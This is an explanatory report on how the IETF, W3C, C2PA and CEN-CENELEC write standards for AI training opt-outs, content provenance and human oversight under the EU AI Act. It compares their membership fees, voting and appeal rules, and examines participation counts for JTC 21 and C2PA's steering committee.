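# Who designs the technical standards for AI consent and control

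## What these standards decide and how they come to bind

A technical standard is a published specification that organisations agree to follow so that their products work together, or so that buyers and regulators can check those products against the same requirements. Most standards are voluntary, and most deal with things like plug shapes and file formats. A newer group deals with artificial intelligence, including how a website tells AI companies not to train on its pages, how a photograph carries a record of its origin, and what a person supervising an AI system that screens job applicants must be able to do. Engineers, company staff and other experts write standards, mostly outside any parliament, and small choices of wording can have large effects.

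A newspaper that wants to refuse AI training can put a notice in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages a website asks crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) not to fetch. If someone then asks a chatbot about a council vote, the chatbot might fetch the paper's report and answer from it, a practice known as grounding, and the reader might never visit the paper's site. Advertising aimed at human visitors pays for many sites, according to the blog post *aipref update*, so losing visits can mean losing revenue. Whether the paper has refused grounding depends on whether "AI training" includes fetching a page to answer a question.

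Under the draft standard now in progress, a refusal of AI training does not cover a chatbot that reads an article to answer one question. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define AI training as "using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", and the chatbot's reading changes no parameters. It belongs to a separate category, "AI Use", which covers material that goes into a generative model without the user supplying it directly. A third category, "Search", covers applications whose main purpose is to pick out pages and send people to them. A newspaper that refuses only training leaves its preference on AI use "unknown", and Keller and Thomson let each AI company decide how to treat an unknown preference. The December 2025 version (Keller and Thomson, 2025) had only two categories, "Foundation Model Production" and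 "Search", and no term for the chatbot's kind of reading, known as grounding. The newer version carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus, and its wording could change again.

European copyright law may also come to treat AI training and retrieval separately. Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the dispute became the first on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the EU. In the non-binding *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He classed retrieval for an answer, unlike training, as an online use of a press publication. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that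 retrieval can infringe press publishers' rights in certain circumstances.

The newspaper's notice is a consent signal, a machine-readable statement by a publisher or author about whether AI systems may use their content. A control requirement is a rule on how people supervise, trace or limit an AI system, and it applies to whoever builds or runs the system. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and somebody then has to specify what the overseer must be able to see and do. A consent signal fails when AI companies ignore it, or when its categories don't cover the use the publisher cares about. A control requirement can fail even when every company complies, if the rule is too weak.

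### The four bodies

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet and publishes them in a numbered series called RFCs. RFC 9309, for example, defines robots.txt. In January 2025 the IETF chartered its AI Preferences working group, AIPREF, to standardise consent signals. The charter, in IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, commits the group to a vocabulary of preferences, ways of attaching them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. It excludes technical enforcement and the auditing of AI training, so publishers will need another way to find out whether anyone complied. The group planned to submit its main documents for approval in August 2026. The September draft of the vocabulary still lacked consensus, which shows that the group missed that date.

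The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standardises the formats and functions that web pages and browsers rely on. It matters to consent because a page could carry a preference inside a format that W3C controls, and the IETF charter leaves such formats to liaison between the two bodies. A W3C community group, working outside the formal standards track, also produced an opt-out, the Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol (TDMRep). Some organisations take part in several of these efforts. For example, IPTC, the news industry's body for metadata standards, has contributed to TDMRep, AIPREF and C2PA.

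The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry consortium, defines the format for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. The format mostly concerns control, specifically whether people can trace where an image came from. Under C2PA's published charter, a steering committee approves the technical working groups and their plans. The consortium's stated aims include turning selected specifications into global standards and getting social media and messaging platforms to adopt them. The format also concerns consent. *LAION Round 2*, written by one of the two editors of the AIPREF vocabulary and published by Wolters Kluwer in December 2025, counts C2PA among the initiatives that offer an AI opt-out using their own vocabularies.

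CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for standardisation and for electrotechnical standardisation, set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. The European Commission has asked the two organisations for standards in ten areas: risk management, data governance and quality, record keeping, transparency to users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern control requirements for high-risk AI systems. These will be harmonised standards, which European bodies write at the Commission's request to support an EU law.

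### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard published by one of these bodies can gain force in three ways. An EU law can reward companies for following it, a legal duty can depend on it to define what the duty requires in practice, or companies large enough to set the norm can deploy it, leaving others to adapt. Publication alone does not legally oblige an AI company to follow a standard.

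Complying with a standard can bring a legal benefit called presumption of conformity, and the European Commission sets out the steps that lead to it. The Commission first issues a standardisation request, which identifies the legal requirements that the standards should cover. Experts at CEN and CENELEC then draft the text, and the two organisations publish it. Publication alone does not confer the benefit. The Commission reviews the substance of the standard against the AI Act and, if it finds that the standard accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is referenced there, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. An annex maps the Act's requirements to the standard's clauses.

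A provider can still ignore the standard and show compliance in some other way, but it then has to make its own case for what "human oversight" requires, while a competitor that followed the standard is presumed to comply. This gives providers a strong reason to follow a formally optional document, and it gives whoever worded the clause on oversight considerable influence over what the Act means in practice.

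The Commission's review is meant to limit that influence, and officials have already found the well-known ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable. This 2023 international standard helps companies set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. The Commission asked for a new standard. It expected CEN and CENELEC to publish the first harmonised standards in 2026, and it would then review them.

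Copyright law relies on standards more loosely. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on works the miner can lawfully access. The permission does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner". Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means as an example for online content. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) confirms that an AI provider needs the rightsholder's authorisation to mine reserved works. The Directive does not prescribe a format for the reservation, so a publisher can have a clear legal right to refuse mining without knowing what code to use to exercise it.

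Courts have partly clarified what "machine-readable" means. In a photographer's case against LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets for AI training, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg tied the term to automatic execution. According to the law firm Garrigues, the ruling requires that software be able to find the reservation of rights, interpret it and apply it reliably. The ruling then went to Germany's highest civil court for review. The vocabulary editor, writing for Wolters Kluwer, welcomes the test but doubts that judges can do much more. A court assesses one set of facts against the technology of the time, so it cannot supply a shared vocabulary for crawlers to apply across the web.

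The AI Act raises the stakes of that missing vocabulary. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting Article 4(3) reservations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code, gives them a way to demonstrate that they do. Most of the largest American and European model companies have signed it, according to Alissa Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*; she directs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. Measure 1.3 of the copyright chapter, whose text artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains two commitments:

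- Signatories will use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt as RFC 9309 specifies it, and any later version that the IETF shows to be technically feasible and implementable by AI providers and content providers alike.
- Signatories will also comply with other suitable machine-readable protocols if international or European standards organisations have adopted them. A protocol without such approval can still qualify if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders and generally agreed in a process at EU level.

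The commitment on robots.txt gives the IETF an unusual role. If the IETF publishes a new version and shows that it works, the signatories' obligations under the Code grow without a vote in Brussels. Slides from W3C (2025) describe the measure as pointing "indirectly" to both TDMRep and AIPREF. That description is about right, because it is debatable whether a protocol from a community group counts as "adopted" by a standards organisation.

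The Commission, meanwhile, plans to publish its own list of opt-out protocols on which stakeholders generally agree and to review it at least every two years, according to CADE Project's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. It will expect signatories, and other providers that the Act covers, to respect the listed protocols. The Commission told Parliament in 2026 that the process was still under way.

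According to the Code's recitals, following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law. Measure 1.3 covers crawling for text and data mining and for training models, but it does not mention grounding, so it does little to resolve the newspaper's complaint about the council story.

Standards can play a similar role in other duties under the Act. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format, and the marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible. It is judged against the acknowledged state of the art, which relevant technical standards may reflect. C2PA's format is an obvious candidate, though the Act does not name it.

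Companies can deploy a standard without a law requiring it. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour a policy token, a single robots.txt entry with which a site can refuse AI training at all four. An Anthropic engineer had written the specification. Kelley submitted it to the IETF the same day as an individual draft, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It has no formal standing, and no working group has adopted it. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper argues that this one differs because of who has promised to implement it. If site owners rewrite their robots.txt files to suit the four companies, the token may become a de facto standard regardless of the outcome of the IETF's own work.

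Companies that deploy a signal also decide what it covers. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* presents the token as a "voluntary effort" concerning training. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google the same token will also keep a site out of Gemini answers that draw on web pages, a use called grounding. So one line in the newspaper's robots.txt will refuse both training and grounding at Google, but only training at OpenAI. Google's existing token, Google-Extended, already combined Gemini training and grounding in one opt-out, without affecting Google Search. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* reports that Google began testing a separate control for AI features in Search in June 2026, by which time the UK's competition regulator had made it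 a binding requirement.

### Access, presence and influence

Asking who designs these standards can mean asking about access, presence or influence, and an answer about one can mislead about the others. Access means who may take part, which each body's rules on membership and voting determine. Presence means who does take part by joining the mailing list, paying the fee and continuing to attend meetings. Influence means whose position ends up in the text.

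An attendance list is useful but incomplete evidence of who influences a standard. It matters if thirty people from one industry attend and only two from everyone else. But officials can influence a committee without drafting any text, an editor can fail to bring about agreement, and a company can affect the outcome while hardly taking part.

European Commission officials attend JTC 21's plenary, working group and task group meetings, and the Commission says explicitly that they do not draft. A count of contributions to the text would therefore barely include them. But the Commission later decides whether the standard goes forward to the Official Journal, and the other participants know this, so an official's objection probably carries more weight than a page of wording proposed by someone else.

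An editor of a standard can propose wording but can't make a divided group accept it or stop companies from releasing alternatives. One of the AIPREF vocabulary's editors reported in Wolters Kluwer that the work had largely stalled since the summer of 2025, with two terms defined and no agreement on either. While the group argued over its categories, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, launched its own set of signals that September. In December, a collective supported mainly by US publishers and content delivery networks released a rival licensing protocol.

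Cooper describes OpenAI's contributions to AIPREF as minimal, while participants from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active throughout. But OpenAI's promise to honour the policy token helps give that draft its weight, which someone who studied only the group's mailing list would miss.

A company may send many participants and end up with a text that suits it without having caused that result. Others may have wanted the same thing, or the group may have chosen the wording because it was the easiest to implement. Better evidence would show what a participant asked for, who objected, and how the text changed afterwards. Some influence leaves no such record because it keeps a subject from being discussed at all. AIPREF's charter excluded enforcement and auditing, so a party that wanted them excluded did not have to argue for that during drafting. The charter alone does not show who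 pressed for the exclusion, or whether anyone needed to.

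## The written rules on who may join, draft and block

Access is easier to check than presence or influence because all four bodies have written rules on participation. Anyone can take part for free at the IETF, in a W3C community group or in the lowest membership tier of C2PA. Where votes exist, voting usually costs money, and separate rules govern who can hold up a text. An outsider can force a review of a W3C decision without paying anything. A company can pay C2PA $5,000 a year and still have no vote on the final approval of a specification.

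### Getting in

The IETF has no members. According to the IETF's *Contributing to AI Preferences*, anyone who contributes to AIPREF's work is part of the group. People take part as individuals, so an engineer at Google and a volunteer at a charity have the same formal standing. Posting to the mailing list is free. The IETF charges for its meetings, but its policy, RFC 9501, requires it to keep a free option for attending online.

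W3C sells annual memberships to organisations, priced by their revenue, type and location. In its dollar table for high-income countries, a company with revenue of $1 billion or more pays $77,000. Most non-profits pay $7,900, which W3C's *Membership Fees* still listed for April 2026. An organisation with ten or fewer employees and revenue below $3 million pays $2,250, but only if it has not belonged to W3C in the previous two years. A small charity that remains a member will presumably have to pay $7,900 later.

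Under W3C's *Process Document* (2023), a working group's chair can invite outside experts to join without paying for membership, if the staff member assigned to the group agrees. Invited experts can vote unless the group's charter rules it out. They must state who will fund their participation and whether their organisation intends to join W3C, and explain why if it doesn't. W3C revised the document in August 2025, but its summary of the changes lists no changes to these rules.

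Community groups are more open still. According to W3C's *Community and Business Group Process*, anyone may join one without a fee, and whoever proposes a group may write its first operating rules. But a community group's report is not a W3C standard, and W3C does not require such reports to move to the standards track.

C2PA is a project of the Joint Development Foundation, a non-profit linked to the Linux Foundation that supplies ready-made legal structures for standards work. C2PA has three membership tiers. According to its introductory deck (C2PA, 2025), anyone can join as a contributor, general members must apply, and steering members must be invited. The Joint Development Foundation's *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025), dated October, lists annual fees of $0, $5,000 and $35,000 respectively. The deck, from June, put the steering fee at $27,000, so the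 fee rose by about 30% within months. Steering and general members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which charges separately. C2PA offers a cheaper tier for non-profits.

CEN and CENELEC consist of national standards bodies and national committees from 34 countries. A company or charity that wants to take part in a national decision has to go through one of them. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, describes the process in *Ongoing and past projects*. An organisation first joins its country's mirror committee on AI, which discusses the European drafts and forms a national position. The organisation can then ask the national body to nominate its expert to JTC 21 or to one of the working groups where experts write the text. Each national body sets its own terms and fees.

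An organisation can also apply to be a partner or liaison organisation if it has enough technical expertise or represents enough people. It can then attend meetings, read working documents, submit technical contributions and comment on drafts, but it cannot vote.

### Drafting and deciding

Editors have little formal power in any of the four bodies, but they usually propose the wording that others must argue to change. At the IETF, a senior manager called an area director appoints a working group's chairs, and the chairs choose the editors. At W3C, staff appoint the chair and the chair appoints the editors, who must belong to the group and ensure that drafts reflect its decisions. C2PA's working groups choose their own chairs, and the membership agreement sets no procedure for appointing editors. In JTC 21, working group experts write the drafts and the technical committee makes the key decisions.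 CEN-CENELEC assigns the committee's secretariat to Denmark's national standards body.

The IETF decides by rough consensus, which means its chairs judge whether the group has answered the objections rather than counting votes. In principle, one sound technical objection can outweigh many messages that only express support. This protects a small participant from a company that sends twenty people, but it leaves a good deal to the chairs' judgement.

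W3C defines consensus more exactly, as support from a substantial number of participants with no sustained objection from anyone. The chair can still record a decision over dissent, once the group has fairly considered the dissenters' concerns. Under W3C rules, groups should prefer the proposal that draws the weakest objections, even over one that a large majority supports but a few people strongly oppose. Groups vote only as a last resort to break a deadlock, and each organisation then has one vote, however many people it has sent. A charity that pays $2,250 therefore has the same vote in a working group as a company that pays 34 times as much.

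C2PA's working groups also try for consensus first. If they fail, they need the support of at least 75% of their active steering and general members, and contributors have no vote. A specification that passes then waits at least 30 days before it goes to the steering committee, whose approval makes it final. Under the Joint Development Foundation agreement, the steering committee also:

- approves new members and decides which working groups contributors may join;
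- approves changes to a working group's charter, and so to its scope;
- adopts policies that bind every member;
- decides whether C2PA may submit a draft or finished specification to another standards body;
- can expel a member, demote a steering member to the general tier or close the project, in each case with 75% of the vote.

General members can help write a specification and vote for it in the working group, but they cannot publish it, widen its scope or take it to the International Organization for Standardization without the committee.

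National bodies take the final decisions in CEN and CENELEC, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. A participant therefore has to persuade their own national body first and then the other delegations. Even if an expert persuades a working group, the draft can still fail if enough national committees, most of whose members never attended the group's meetings, vote against it. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC allowed exceptions to their normal procedure for delayed AI standards.

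### Stopping a text

Under RFC 2026, the IETF's basic rules of procedure, anyone who thinks a working group's chairs have misjudged the consensus has two months to start an appeal. The complaint goes first to the chairs and then to the area director. After that it can go to the committee that approves IETF standards and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Appealing is free but takes time, and the people who hear the appeal will mostly ask whether the group followed a fair process and considered the technical arguments.

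W3C gives outsiders an unusually strong way to contest its decisions. Anyone can file a Formal Objection, even if they don't work for a member, and a working group has to deal with objections to its document before it can ask to advance it. Staff first try to mediate. If they fail, the case goes to the W3C Council, which combines two boards that the members mostly elect. W3C's Director, Tim Berners-Lee, decided these cases until 2023, when the Council took over (W3C, 2023).

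Filing an objection is much easier than winning one. W3C's guidance puts the burden on objectors to provide evidence and reasons. Someone who only asserts that a text is bad for privacy should not expect the Council to do the research. The Council can overturn a decision and suggest a fix, but it cannot dictate new wording, so a successful objector goes back to the group that wrote the text.

Members can also appeal certain decisions. If 5% of their representatives support an appeal, W3C must hold a vote of the whole membership. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* (2025) reports that, since the 2025 revision, an appeal fails if turnout is below 5% and needs more than a simple majority if turnout is below 20%.

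The same revision moved some disputes to an earlier stage. It introduced a formal period for refining a working group's charter before members review it, partly to reduce the number of Formal Objections (W3C, 2025). In *Process 2025*, a talk to members, Daoust (2025) described the problem as comments that arrive late, when everyone else has agreed. The refinement period lasts between 28 days and six months, according to PPC Land. Anyone who wants a subject kept out of a future standard can make that case before the group exists, when fewer people are paying attention.

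At C2PA, a small minority of the steering committee can block a specification. The agreement requires a contested decision to get votes in favour from 75% of all active voting members, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. C2PA's *Membership* lists eleven steering members. If all eleven count as active, a contested decision needs nine votes, and any three members can block it by voting no or abstaining.

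Everyone else at C2PA now has fewer grounds for appeal. Under an earlier version of the agreement, also from the Joint Development Foundation, a participant could appeal a working group's decision to its chair on any ground. The October 2025 version limits appeals to procedural errors and sends them to the steering committee. A member who thinks a definition is wrong but accepts that the group followed its procedure cannot appeal.

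Only the national bodies can vote down a European standard. ANEC is one of four organisations with a special status under Annex III of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation. The others represent workers, environmental interests and small businesses. ANEC can place a representative on any CEN or CENELEC committee or working group. It can also give an opinion on whether to adopt a standard, a right that ordinary partner organisations do not have. All four organisations can therefore comment on every draft, but they cannot vote.

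### What outsiders can read

The IETF publishes its drafts, mailing list archives and meeting minutes, so a reader can follow an argument message by message. W3C publishes group charters, drafts, Formal Objections to public documents and the Council's reports. A Council report names the people who took part in the decision but may not attribute a position to any of them. Some charters let only members see the working group's discussions.

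C2PA's agreement describes information from its meetings as "not confidential", but members may not disclose unpublished material without approval from the steering committee or the working group. A charity that objected to a draft would therefore need approval before posting the disputed paragraph online to ask for support. CEN and CENELEC share working documents with participants, while civil society groups outside the committees usually have to wait for the inquiry stage, when national bodies collect comments on a draft. National bodies then sell the finished standard, a practice that EU court rulings on access have called into question.

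| | IETF | W3C | C2PA | CEN and CENELEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Any individual | Any organisation; anyone in a community group | Contributors freely, general members by application, steering members by invitation | National bodies; others through them |
| Annual fee | None | $2,250 for small newcomers, $7,900 for most non-profits, $77,000 for the largest companies (dollar rates, high-income countries) | $0, $5,000 or $35,000, plus Linux Foundation dues for the two paid tiers | Each national body sets its own |
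| Who picks the editors | Working group chairs | The chair, whom staff appoint | No written procedure | The committee and its working groups |
| How it decides | Rough consensus | Consensus, with one vote per organisation as a last resort | Consensus, or 75% of active voting members | Weighted national votes |
| Who can stop a text | Anyone can appeal | Anyone can file a Formal Objection | Just over a quarter of the voting members | National bodies that together hold enough votes |
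| What outsiders can read | Drafts, archives, minutes | Charters, drafts, objections, Council reports | Published specifications | Drafts at the inquiry stage; finished standards, for a price |

### One definition, four routes

A charity with three employees might want to change one definition in each body, and be able to spare half a day a week for each attempt. Each attempt would take 26 working days a year, or about 4% of total staff time if each person works 220 days. Four attempts at once would take nearly half of one employee's year.

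The charity wants the IETF's definition of "AI training" to include grounding. An employee reads the draft and the earlier discussion, proposes new wording on the mailing list and answers the replies. If the chairs find consensus for the change, the editors add it to the draft. If they don't, the employee can raise the point again at last call and then appeal. The charity pays no fees, but the rules set no deadline for settling the question. AIPREF has been working since January 2025 and still has no consensus on its vocabulary, so a year of half-days is a realistic minimum.

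At W3C, the charity could propose the same change for free in the community group behind TDMRep, the text and data mining opt-out. To get the definition into a full W3C standard, it would need a working group whose charter covers the subject. Setting one up requires enough support from members and takes at least eight weeks, with 28 days to refine the charter and 28 for members to review it. The charity would then have to pay $2,250 to join or be invited as an expert. If it lost the argument, it could file a Formal Objection at no extra charge, but it might wait three months or longer for a Council to convene.

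Suppose the charity wants to change which edits a C2PA Content Credential has to describe as made with AI. As a contributor it pays nothing, and it can propose the wording if the steering committee has opened the relevant working group to contributors. If the group splits, the charity has no vote unless it becomes a general member, which costs $5,000 plus Linux Foundation dues, or less if it qualifies for the non-profit tier. Even an uncontested change would then wait at least 30 days for the steering committee, where the charity has no seat.

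The European route has the most steps. The charity might want JTC 21 to define "unwanted bias", a term that ANEC says the proposed AI Act left undefined. It would have to join its national mirror committee, persuade the other members to adopt its wording as the national position and get its expert nominated to the working group. The expert would then have to persuade experts from other countries, and the text would have to pass the national votes. ANEC warns that drafting takes a lot of time and that many organisations have to hire a specialist, which could easily cost more than any of the fees in the table. The charity could save most of that money by joining ANEC's working group on digital issues, which briefs the experts who represent consumers in JTC 21. It would then depend on ANEC, which has no vote, to argue for its definition.

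Under the written rules, the charity's best chances are at the IETF, where nobody has a vote, and at W3C, where its vote would count as much as Google's. The rules show who could act, but not whether any three-person charity has spent a year of half-days on a mailing list, or whether the chairs took its objection as seriously as one from a company whose crawler would have to implement the result. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, has a vote in C2PA's working groups because it is a general member, but the membership agreement doesn't show whether that vote has ever changed the wording of a specification.

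## Counts of who takes part

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, so the best-known count of the committee comes mostly from LinkedIn. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found 143 people who claimed to be involved. The committee's secretariat had not answered a request for names. The researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whose involvement others had clearly described in posts, and found a few more in speaker profiles and similar pages.

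| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55%. More than half of the 54 company representatives came from European businesses, which typically had one person each. Nearly a quarter, or roughly 13, worked for US corporations, about as many people as came from all of civil society. They came from a handful of firms, with four each from Microsoft and IBM, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Huawei also had four representatives.

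Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to suspect that some kinds of member report themselves more than others. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has a much stronger commercial reason than a civil servant to put JTC 21 on a profile. Some people may also write "JTC 21" when they sit only on their country's mirror committee. Several insiders told the researchers that the list looked accurate, but the researchers could not confirm every name.

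The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number of registered experts as more than 200, so the 143 people counted are not the full membership. If there were exactly 200 experts and all 143 people were among them, the combined share working for companies or consultancies would be between 39%, if none of the missing 57 did, and 68%, if all of them did. The share would be below half if fewer than 22 of the 57 did, which is quite possible if LinkedIn undercounts officials and academics.

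### A survey with the opposite majority

The European Commission has described the committee's makeup in two ways that seem to conflict. In its January 2025 response, it acknowledged that industry was still the majority but said it had no official figures. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who was examining a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, it wrote that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

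The January statement is weak support for the LinkedIn count because officials could not have counted employers from the membership list they can see, which gives only the national standards body that appointed each expert. The later statement rests on a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible participants but says it cannot fully guarantee that they are representative.

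A response rate of 75% is good for a voluntary questionnaire, but 49 people did not respond. If just over half of the 146 respondents came from outside industry, at most 72 came from industry. If all 49 non-respondents also worked for companies, industry would make up 62% of the committee. There is no particular reason to think they all do, but the survey alone cannot rule out an industry majority.

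The bigger problem is that the Commission does not define "independents", so a self-employed consultant could reasonably tick that box. Moving the 24 consultants whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry out of that category cuts industry's share from 55% to 38% and gives everyone else a 62% majority, with no change in who takes part. The survey also went to observers, including seven Commission officials, who may have counted as public authorities if they answered.

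Small businesses are hard to classify as well. ETUC's December 2025 newsletter lists Small Business Standards, which represents small and medium-sized companies, under civil society, but someone else could just as easily count it as industry.

CEN and CENELEC claim more broadly that no earlier work on AI standards in Europe has involved as wide a range of stakeholders as JTC 21. They name the kinds of participant but give no numbers, and a committee can include every kind of stakeholder while companies fill most of the seats. The field is also young, so there is little earlier work to compare with. Corporate Europe Observatory's own material gives the claim some support, though. It cites a 2004 study of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in which non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants, compared with 9% for civil society in JTC 21. The figures are twenty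 years apart and come from different methods, so they suggest an improvement but can't show how large it is.

According to the same announcement, the two organisations asked JTC 21 in October 2025 to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts who were already active. The working groups would then receive each draft for information and final comments. A headcount of the whole committee is therefore a poor guide to who finished those six texts.

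### Consultants and their clients

Consultants are the largest source of doubt in these totals because they do not have to disclose publicly whom they are paid to represent. Speakers at JTC 21 meetings are identified by name and country. Deloitte and Ernst & Young each have several people on the committee, and both firms have clients in many industries. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations pay consultants to speak for them in the national bodies of countries where the corporations have no office, but the group does not estimate how often this happens.

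Even a few such arrangements would change the count for one company a lot. If three of the 24 consultants worked for Microsoft, it would have seven representatives instead of four, but a list of employers would still show four. The LinkedIn study can also overstate industry's share, because it counts consultants working for a ministry or a charity as industry. Other consultants may have no client for this work and attend because knowing the standard early helps them sell advice on it later. So 38% is best read as the lower figure for industry's share of the sample and 55% as the upper one, unless some of the 29 unclassified people also speak for companies.

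### National committees and plenaries

Three national bodies publish who sits on their AI committees, which makes for better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. These committees also settle the national positions behind the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory went through all three lists:

- At AFNOR in France, industry makes up more than half of the committee, academics and researchers 18% and civil society 4%.
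- At BSI in the UK, which still takes part in European standardisation after Brexit, over half of the 89 members come from industry and two come from civil society.
- On the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry, and Philips alone has more branches represented than there are civil society organisations.

Industry has a majority on all three lists, and civil society has a smaller share on the French and British lists than in JTC 21 itself. But these three countries chose to publish their lists, so they cannot be treated as representative of all 34.

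ETUC's newsletter for June 2025 reports more than 160 participants at the May plenary in Stavanger. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the November plenary in Copenhagen, which suggests that around a dozen member countries sent nobody. The consumer and trade union organisations attended, along with Equinet, which brings together equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online. People from SaferAI, a non-profit, attended as part of their national delegations, so a count by delegation would have missed them. Such a count would also split the employees of one multinational among several countries.

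Civil society groups do not have enough experts to cover every country. ETUC (2026) told a CEN-CENELEC seminar that it does not have 34 experts, one for each national member. The EU gives it an average of €366,000 a year for all its standardisation work, including AI, which would come to less than €11,000 for each of 34 experts. In 2025, ANEC set up a task force to prepare people for the national AI committees, starting with nine members from eight countries.

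### One committee, three counts

A group's share of a committee depends on what is counted. In an invented committee of 20 people, one cloud company sends four members, and six other companies, three consultancies, four universities and three charities send one each. Five of the 20 edit drafts: two from the cloud company, one from another company, one consultant and one academic.

| | Share of people (20) | Share of employers (17) | Share of editors (5) |
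|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | 20% | 6% | 40% |
| Other companies | 30% | 35% | 20% |
| Consultancies | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Universities | 20% | 24% | 20% |
| Charities | 15% | 18% | 0% |

The cloud company can accurately call itself one of 17 organisations, though a critic could point out that it holds two of the five editing jobs. The charities have their largest share when employers are counted, but they have no editors. If two of the three consultants also work for the cloud company, it has six people on the committee instead of four, or 30% of the members. It also has three of the five editors if one of those two is the consultant who serves as an editor.

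The real figures for Microsoft vary in a similar way. Its four current employees were 3% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, but Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations, about 9% if there are 34. Seven international AI standards relevant to JTC 21's work had a listed editor. Six of the seven editors came from companies, including two (29%) from Microsoft. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, and an editor needs the group's consent, but these roles still give Microsoft more opportunities to shape a text than its 3% share of the membership would suggest.

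Counting roles can help smaller participants too, since a headcount does not show which organisations lead groups and which only follow the work. According to the European Commission, Small Business Standards convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group. ECOS, the environmental organisation, is on the same list of participants but seems to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

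Few members of any kind do much writing. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right for other countries, percentages of the full membership mostly reflect people who read the drafts or attend occasionally.

### C2PA's steering committee

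C2PA publishes its members' names, but how to classify them is uncertain. Under C2PA's charter, each steering member designates one person to the committee, so counting people gives the same total as counting employers. The dates below come from C2PA's *News*.

| Date | Joined the steering committee |
|---|---|
| February 2021 | Adobe, Arm, BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, as founders |
| May 2021 | Twitter |
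| March 2022 | Sony |
| June 2023 | Publicis Groupe |
| February 2024 | Google |
| May 2024 | OpenAI |
| September 2024 | Meta, then Amazon a week later |
| July 2026 | TikTok |

Three of these companies have since left the committee. Arm is now a general member, and Intel and X (formerly Twitter) are contributors. The Linux Foundation's *Meta Joins the C2PA Steering Committee* (2024) still listed Intel as a committee member. TikTok moved up to the committee from general membership, and C2PA (2026) said TikTok would bring experience from its early, large-scale use of Content Credentials.

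New members since 2024 have changed the committee's make-up more than its size. When Google joined, C2PA named seven existing steering members, of which only Adobe and Microsoft were large software or platform companies. Today seven of the eleven members are such companies (Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok). The other four are the BBC, the advertising group Publicis, the electronics and entertainment company Sony, and Truepic, which sells tools for verifying images.

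A contested decision needs nine votes when all eleven members are active. The seven software and platform companies are two votes short, but if Sony and Truepic also count as technology companies, the group has exactly nine and could outvote the BBC and Publicis. The membership list gives no evidence that these companies vote as a bloc, and they compete with one another in several markets.

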